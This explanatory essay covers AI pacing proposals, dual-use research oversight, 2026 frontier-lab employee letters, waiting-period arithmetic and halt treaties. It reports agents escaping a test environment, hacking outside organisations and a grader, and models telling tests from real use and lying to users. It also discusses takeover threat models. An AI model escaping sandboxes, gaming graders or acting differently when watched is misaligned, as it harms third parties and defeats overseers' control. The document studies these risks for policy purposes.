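# Pacing AI Capability to Safety Understanding, and Dual-Use Research Oversight as a Model

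## What pacing and dual-use oversight mean

Pacing AI means deliberately limiting how fast models gain capability so that safety work can keep up. Development continues under pacing. Under a halt, which is a stronger measure, developers stop above some level of capability and resume only once they meet stated conditions. Dual-use research oversight comes from the life sciences, where funders, universities and governments review experiments whose results could help people or harm them. The two subjects developed separately, but they are connected because a rule that limits AI progress to what safety work can keep up with needs reviewers of some kind, and biology has had reviewers for years.

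A frontier model is one whose capability is at or near the highest yet reached. Capability means what a model can do, even if its developer doesn't permit it or the model doesn't tend to do it. Safety understanding means how well people can predict, explain, monitor and correct a model's behaviour. The worry behind pacing is that capability may be growing faster than safety understanding.

### How developers make and test a frontier model

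The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the standard account of the stages in which developers build AI models. In pre-training, a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. For a language model, the mistake is usually a bad guess at the next fragment of text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little direction in how to use it.

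Post-training shapes how a model uses what it learned in pre-training. The most relevant technique here is reinforcement learning, in which developers set the model tasks, score its answers, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Since the start of 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them, rather than from size alone. A limit on only the size of the pre-training run would therefore miss much of what now makes models better.

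At no stage does anyone write down what the finished model will do. Developers choose the data and the scoring, and then they have to find out what they got. Alignment is the work of making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intended. Misalignment, as the Fortune reporter Nolan explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), may stay hidden until a system has more autonomy or capability. Capability evaluation is a different exercise. Evaluators test whether a model can do some particular thing, such as find unknown flaws in widely used software or help a novice with a dangerous pathogen. (A model might be perfectly able to write malware and never do so unprompted. It would fail a capability test and pass an alignment one.)

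Both kinds of test have a known weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk after release. It also notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Good behaviour is hard to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested, and Rodriguez recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time.

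Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI models help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that the full loop had not arrived and was not inevitable, but its *When AI builds itself* contains a lot of data on how much of the work Claude had already taken over. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

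Anthropic repeats a fixed exercise with every new model, and the results are more informative than the code counts. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not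 carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The evidence that Claude can run experiments towards a goal someone else has set is strong, but the evidence that it can choose the goal is much weaker. All of this evidence comes from one company studying itself.

### What a slowdown would slow

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing the release of models, their training, or the use of AI to build AI, and people who argue about it often mean different things.

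Slowing release means customers get a finished model later, or only some of them get it. The US government slowed releases in mid-2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. A delay like that gives outsiders time to prepare, but the developer can keep using the model in-house, where outsiders see very little. During a six-month delay, for example, a company could use the model to train a better one.

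Slowing training delays the next, more capable model. As Rodriguez points out, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today. Two companies have each decided on their own to slow training briefly. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security, after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column.

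Slowing the use of AI to build AI targets the loop in which models help make more capable successors. The simplest version is a waiting period, a set time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to make its successors more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed 60 to 90 days. Rodriguez's reason for singling out this use is that pausing would set a company back further as AI automates more of the research. If OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. If a competitor had AI that could do all of the research, with thousands of copies running around the clock, the same pause might put OpenAI several months behind, and the competitor's research would be speeding up in the meantime. This is an argument for settling the rules early, but it assumes that research would speed up that much once AI does all of it. Rodriguez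 says that many experts expect this and that nobody knows.

### Dual use and pairing

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when it can serve both good and bad ends. A locksmith's manual, for example, can help either a locked-out family or a burglar get into a house. In biology, the standard worry is an experiment that identifies which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. The results help health agencies watch for those mutations in wild viruses and give vaccine makers a head start, but they also show anyone with the skill and desire to cause an epidemic which changes to make.

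Almost any finding could help somebody do harm, so biologists use a narrower category called dual-use research of concern, which covers life-science research that someone could readily misapply to cause serious, widespread harm. The flu experiment also counts as gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most gain-of-function research is harmless, but the disputed kind could make a pathogen more dangerous.

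AI easily fits the general definition of dual use. A system that writes working code can write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers can summarise them for someone planning an attack. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that many frontier capabilities are dual-use "in a way that may justify pacing at this point". But the concept covers only the part of the problem that involves people misusing a result. A misaligned model might also do something that neither its developer nor its user wanted.

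Pairing means making a hazardous advance conditional on matching protective work. That work consists of countermeasures that reduce the hazard, such as a vaccine, a software patch, or a method for monitoring a model. "Pairing" is a working label, and "dual-use pairing" has no settled meaning in either field. The idea in this form doesn't come from any particular author.

In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important systems, and the bottleneck in cyber defence moved from finding flaws to patching them. Under pairing, wider access to a model with that ability would wait until patching had caught up. Pairing attaches this condition to one advance rather than governing the overall speed of the frontier, as pacing does, so nothing has to slow down if the countermeasure is ready in time. Jason Bohrer,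 a safety researcher at Meta, comes close to the idea in asking that safety advance "in lockstep with AI capabilities". The hard part of pairing is deciding whether a countermeasure matches the capability.

### From a six-month pause to tools for pacing

On 22 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, labs and outside experts to spend it writing shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) explains that the institute did not mean to stop all AI research or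 the use of products already on the market, so the proposal was narrower than many people assumed.

The labs did not pause. The proposal also had a gap in its design, since the pause would last six months regardless of what anyone learned in that time. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal to tie pauses to test results, points out that the 2023 calls for a moratorium were not tied to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

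In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, which Time printed in full, ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no proposal about the pace of AI development. An open letter in October 2025 called for a halt to work on superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe (Fortune, 2025).

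In 2026 the request began to come from inside the companies. Anthropic argued in June that the world would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, a line that Scientific American quoted. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

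The signers make one request, that the US government support international work on the technical and political tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask any company to slow down. They argue that AI research may soon be largely automated, that capability could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stops each company and country from slowing alone. "Automated AI development" suggests the use of AI to build AI, but the signers also write of pacing "frontier-wide progress", which is broader. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta who signed, commented that much more clarity was needed on what the phrase meant.

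The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signers on the first day, and the total later reached 1,386. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a copy of the first day's list by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, with 267 of the total anonymous. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. The signers are a modest share of staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, uses LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The last figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signers work in other parts of Google.

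OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so it was not a revolt against management. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some critics saw the statement as an attempt to write rules that would suit large companies. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the signers he knew were all sincere. He may well be right, but sincere people can still ask for rules that happen to favour their employers.

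Seventy signers had left public comments by the end of the first day, and they agree on little beyond the value of having the option to slow AI development. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". David Clyde, also at OpenAI, fears every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expects pacing to be extremely difficult and thinks it could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

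They also differ over who should act and what slowing means. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, warns that many slowdown proposals would put control of AI into a few hands. For Grace Atwood of Anthropic, slowing down means directing more research at safety, not doing less research. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers "don't want a pause". That is consistent with the request they made, but not with Clyde's view. We can't tell from the comments how common each view is, since only about one signer in sixteen wrote a comment.

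Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) describes the essay as a call to slow AI capability development until safety research catches up. Ya Libnan notes that there were still no new laws by early December.

The first question is whether AI capability should advance only as fast as people learn to understand and manage its risks. The second is whether biology's oversight of dual-use research offers a model for governing that pace. If the answer to the first is yes, the second is hard to avoid, because somebody has to judge how hazardous an advance is, set conditions on it and check that developers have met them. Biologists, their funders and their governments have been trying to do this for about two decades. The Future of Life Institute drew this connection in 2023, in a footnote that lists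 gain-of-function research among the things on which society has "hit pause".

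## The case for pacing capability to safety

Amodei made his case for pacing in two essays. In September 2026 he argued that AI companies have to slow down, and on 30 November he proposed what a law to slow them down should contain.

### Why slow down now

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concludes that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, so that the work of preventing harm can keep up. His argument comes down to five premises:

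1. Since about the summer of 2026 AI has advanced much faster, mainly because models do more of the work of building their successors. If nobody restrains this loop, capability could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.
2. Current models already misbehave in ways that would be catastrophic in more capable ones.
3. Developers could learn to prevent much of this misbehaviour by studying current models, but they need time to do it.
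4. Commercial competition pushes companies not to take that time.
5. Stopping altogether would be worse than slowing down, because it would forgo AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states.

Amodei bases the claim about misbehaviour mostly on the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Without being asked, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. They also sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the grader scoring them. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic harm. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

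The argument holds even if that forecast is wrong by years. It does depend on misalignment persisting as capability rises, which isn't guaranteed, since developers also train newer models to behave better. Amodei replies that the problem isn't limited to one company, and the record supports him. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several similar cases from the same months. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked another company during a security test, and Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three.

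Amodei thinks that slowing AI made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, labs would have had little on which to test the safety protocols that the Future of Life Institute wanted them to write. Today's models show many of the failures that researchers want to understand. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

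By this reasoning, if time is worth more when the available models are closer to the dangerous ones, a year saved in 2028 may be worth more than a year saved now. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, argues similarly that the most valuable time to slow down is late, when smarter AI can help with the safety work. But it also gives reasons to begin early. Governments and companies need practice, and a government that plans to wait for a later milestone may change its mind, or may agree that the milestone has been reached only after developers have passed more dangerous ones. A small slowdown now therefore makes a large one later more likely to work, which supports a modest start, roughly what Amodei wants.

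Under pacing as Amodei describes it, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, outside evaluators would confirm that they had, and progress would "still seem fast". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives three reasons for rejecting a full stop: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason would disappear if every country stopped together. thezvi complains that Amodei never says whether he would want a pause that included everyone, and doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build safely or would notice if it couldn't. Both complaints seem right, since the choice between slowing and stopping depends on what he believes on these points.

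The September plan had three steps. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree, with their governments' support, on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would start with narrow international deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later add a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement.

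### Assessment, testing and inspection

The September essay did not specify most of the mechanism. On 18 November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how anyone would carry it out. Amodei's second essay, twelve days later, answers part of that complaint with five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and capability thresholds. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wants a law rather than voluntary promises because a single company that failed to follow safety standards could endanger the public, even if most others followed them.

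Under the risk assessment principle, a company would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, whereas existing rules mostly concern commercial release. Companies would also publicly disclose serious incidents. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, adds that companies would share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators but wouldn't necessarily publish it, which matters for enforcement.

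Such a requirement is hard to write in a way that stops an unwilling company from complying only on paper. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game, and points to Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with California's transparency law and keeps a separate safety policy. Someone outside the company therefore needs to be able to check the assessment, and the next two principles provide for this.

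Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. They would also attack the company's defences to see whether an intruder could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the testers found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model, subject to a defined administrative process.

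Amodei had proposed a milder version five months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explained that Anthropic had until then asked only for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory testing and a power to block deployment. The November version extends that power to training and to use inside the company. This is a large change, because blocking a release does not stop a company from using the model internally.

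Between tests, embedded evaluators would see whether a company does what it claims. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to The Indian Express, they would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment staff. They would check safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei calls embedding them the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. A waiting period, for instance, is of little use unless someone can see what a company's models are working on. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators voluntarily, though thezvi doubts that their access fully matches what was promised.

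### The waiting period

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a long passage in which he notes that companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. The far end is the full loop, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks this may be possible soon and that no company should allow it. It is difficult to decide where to draw the line between the two ends. A waiting period sets the limit by time, so legislators don't have to decide how much help from AI is too much.

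The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would start when a developer finished training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version, a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. Once the company clears a new model for internal use, its staff can use it during the wait for security, alignment and safety research, but not for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer. He says in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that even a limited delay prevents a new model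 from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

Suppose that building each model takes *T* days and requires using the previous model throughout. If the developer must wait *w* days before using each new model, it completes 365/(*T* + *w*) generations a year, so a longer wait means fewer generations.

| Days to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
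|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

When each generation takes 120 days, Anthropic's wait removes only a tenth of the generations. When each takes 30 days, it removes about a third, and a 90-day wait removes three quarters. So the rule has little effect while progress is slow and its largest effect when the loop speeds up, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it down. The rule also limits a developer to 365/*w* generations a year, where *w* is the wait in days, however quickly AI learns to build its successor. That limit is about four generations with a 90-day wait and 26 with a 14-day one.

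Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, called Amodei's proposed waiting periods "too fast" in remarks that Common Dreams reprints, and said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from today's pace. He is clearly right about the 14-day version, since it would allow 26 generations a year. Even the 90-day version would let a developer that now takes 120 days per generation go from three generations a year to nearly four.

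Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, bases his objection on a similar calculation. If six more generations separate us from an AI that nobody can control, six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days. With 90-day waits, the delay would be 540 days, or about a year and a half, which is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. Häggström's objection is therefore much stronger against what Anthropic has done than against the law Amodei wants. He knows about the longer proposal, but complains that Amodei won't adopt it unless competitors do too.

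The table probably overstates the effect of any wait, though, because developers run overlapping projects. During one model's wait, other teams can prepare data, design experiments and train the next model.

They can also keep using older models. Suppose a generation takes 30 days with the newest model's help and 60 days with its predecessor's. During a 14-day wait, the older model does nearly a quarter of the work, and the new one finishes the rest in 23 days. The total is 37 days, compared with 44 if work stopped during the wait. If the wait were 90 days, the older model would finish the job in 60, before the new one was allowed to start. A wait therefore slows research only to the extent that the newest model is better at it than the models already in use.

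The exemption for safety work is another loophole, because research on making models follow instructions, for example, often makes them more useful as well. The rule would also cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so its effect depends on how "significantly" is defined. If the threshold is high, a developer could advance in small steps that never trigger the rule. If it is low, the developer could save up improvements and release them in fewer, larger steps, which would reduce the number of generations without slowing the growth in capability.

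### Capability thresholds

The last of the five principles comes closest to pacing capability to safety. A qualified government agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model that crossed them unless it had made corresponding improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. A cap would treat careful and reckless companies alike, whereas thresholds would let a company continue if its safety work had kept up.

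Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no threshold values. The unit for a threshold isn't obvious either, although Amodei welcomes OpenAI's suggestion to measure capability by a model's pretraining loss. The larger gap is in measuring safety, because a rule that requires safety improvements to match capability gains needs some way to tell when they do. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think that scientists and regulators can't yet determine a model's future dangers reliably. They fear that companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, nobody can apply the principle, even though the condition it sets is correct.

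Amodei attaches further conditions to the package. A federal law should mainly set a floor, so that states can go further in most areas, and a company that complies should remain liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Anthropic has lobbied in the other direction. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, observes that the only federal bill the company had promoted by then was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. This is a good reason to doubt how hard Anthropic will push for Amodei's principles, though not a reason to think they are wrong.

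### Moving resources instead of capping capability

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is more doubtful than Amodei. In its response to the employees' letter, it found real evidence that AI was taking over AI research, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up capability or how dangerous the result would be. It therefore proposed a conditional form of pacing. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff out of that research. These resources could go to diffusion (running existing models for customers and building new applications) or to work that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by making society more resilient to them.

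The limit applies to a company's spending on risky automated research, and takes effect only once such research crosses a threshold. The institute says that AI capabilities might still improve much faster under this rule than they do today, but it wants to prevent a jump in hacking ability like the one that came with Claude Mythos from happening every day.

The conditional design makes agreement easier. People who expect automated research to stall can accept a threshold because they expect no company ever to cross it. The institute also argues that having no plan is risky for people who want fast progress, since a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. But the institute's thresholds are as undefined as Amodei's. For now, it is asking for preparation, including at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal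 body that would write guidelines for managing rapid capability growth.

The AI Futures Project proposes much more specific and much harsher measures. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at about the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin sooner, but all favour moderate trials now. The simplest of its four options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. The group treats the pause as a stopgap until subtler rules are ready.

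One of those subtler rules would divide up each company's computing power. At least 70%, for example, would go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. The customers' share keeps revenue coming in. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research, which is also a problem for Amodei's exemption, so the group would make companies publish the code and results of nearly everything they run on the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would pay for the work and then give the benefits to its competitors. However, a company may keep its most advanced code out of experiments that it has to publish, and the experiments would then reveal less about its real models. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

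An alternative is to make companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. That is three times the top of Amodei's range. In the simple calculation above, a nine-month wait allows about one generation a year, whether a generation takes 120 days to build or 30. The public would probably get each model before its developer could use it for research, which reverses the usual order and gives society time to react. The group would like to exempt safety research, but would drop the exemption if companies could exploit it too easily.

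The group would prefer a system that limits risk directly, if a government could run it well. Independent assessors with the same kind of access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that chance below a maximum. A company with strong evidence of safety could move faster, and one that caught its model trying to align a successor to itself would have to withdraw that model, which a general slowdown wouldn't require. The group's illustrative maximum is 1% a month. This is looser than it sounds, because three companies at 1% a month for 18 months would together create about a 42% chance of a takeover. The group similarly estimates that the US might lower the risk to around 40% while staying ahead of China, down from 75% at full speed. It also points out that the Federal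 Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

So the aviation comparison that Amodei favours is a better guide to how regulation would operate than to the level of safety anyone expects from it. The risk limit would also depend on judgement throughout. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The group thinks shares of computing power would be harder to abuse, because they apply equally to every company and cheating is easier to prove.

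## The case for halting development until safety is shown

The AI Futures Project thinks even a US slowdown might leave around a 40% chance of an AI takeover. Advocates of a halt see estimates like this as a reason to stop development. They think that if present methods can't make a superhuman system safe, slowing down only postpones the disaster.

Advocates of a halt would require the developer to prove that the next system was safe before building it. The difference from Amodei's plan matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because his testers would have no grounds to block a model, whereas a halt would continue. His capability thresholds do shift some of the burden of proof to the company, though.

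Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, supports a burden of this kind within a single country. He argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that companies should have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He thinks the safety case should be at least as detailed as those in nuclear power or commercial aviation, and that it should be illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party certifies that the system meets clear standards.

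### Why arriving later may not help

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. In outline:

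1. Developers grow an AI through automated training instead of writing its behaviour, so nobody can set its goals by hand or reliably predict what it will do in new situations.
2. Many different goals can produce good behaviour in training, and the AI will probably end up with some that nobody intended.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would kill people, either to stop them from building a rival or as a side effect of whatever else it was doing.
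4. People couldn't stop it, so they would have no chance to learn from the failure and try again.
5. Methods that work on weaker AI can't be trusted to work on the first system that is too powerful to correct.

The case against pacing depends mostly on the last premise. Amodei could accept much of the rest and still believe that researchers can learn from today's models how to prevent failures in later ones. Extra time would help if he is right. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that another year or two with today's models would teach researchers little about the system that matters.

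Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the same institute, give some of the evidence for this pessimism in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They note that users can still get around models' safeguards fairly easily, and that models exploit flaws in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. If developers can't solve these easier problems, they argue, there is little reason to expect them to solve the harder ones in time. This is good evidence that developers aren't ready now, but much weaker evidence that studying today's models won't make them ready. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend their view of how hard alignment is.

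Their case for a halt requires a much lower probability of extinction than the book's near-certainty. They think even a 10% chance is unacceptable, and note that governments take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Amodei puts the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, so someone could accept his estimate, reject the book's, and still want a halt.

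### A draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty in November 2025 to show what a halt would require. It limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

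These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were above the limit. People could keep using them, since nobody can recall public weights, but couldn't improve them much through further training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

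A developer would have to disclose the code, data and expected number of operations for a run in the monitored range. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

Inspectors can't enforce such limits unless they know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. The threshold of 16 fits the training limits because, at half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of nearly 100 could complete a banned run in about four months.

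New chips are easier to track, because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and another, ASML, is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inside declared facilities, inspectors would check that chips were running existing models rather than training new ones. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running models does, so slow cables can largely rule it out. Inspectors could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and rerun a sample of the declared work. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

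The draft's restrictions on research are its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 unmonitored chips could do in a week. One invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

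The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on training methods that could evade monitoring, and on better AI chips. Some of this work is banned, and the ban also covers funding, publishing and teaching it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To verify the ban, officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum, and a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI, and they would be much harder to catch than a company with a data centre.

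The halt could last for decades. The conditions for lifting it might include years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. The United States and China would initially run the agreement, and each would have a veto, so either could keep the restrictions in place after the other was satisfied.

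Scher and colleagues admit several weaknesses in their draft. Governments don't yet have the political will, and the numerical limits are best guesses. New methods that need less computing power could make the limits ineffective. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, one that withdrew might build superintelligence before others could stop it.

They also focused on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem capable enough for their use to speed up progress toward superintelligence much. They warned that AI able to automate much of AI research would require controls on use as well, which would be more invasive. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code, so the warning already applies. A treaty signed today would have to give inspectors a way to see what existing models were working on.

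### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order companies to disconnect or disable dangerous systems.

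The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. An earlier summary by the sponsors, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered AI that only matches people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The change matters a great deal because today's best models might arguably meet the earlier description.

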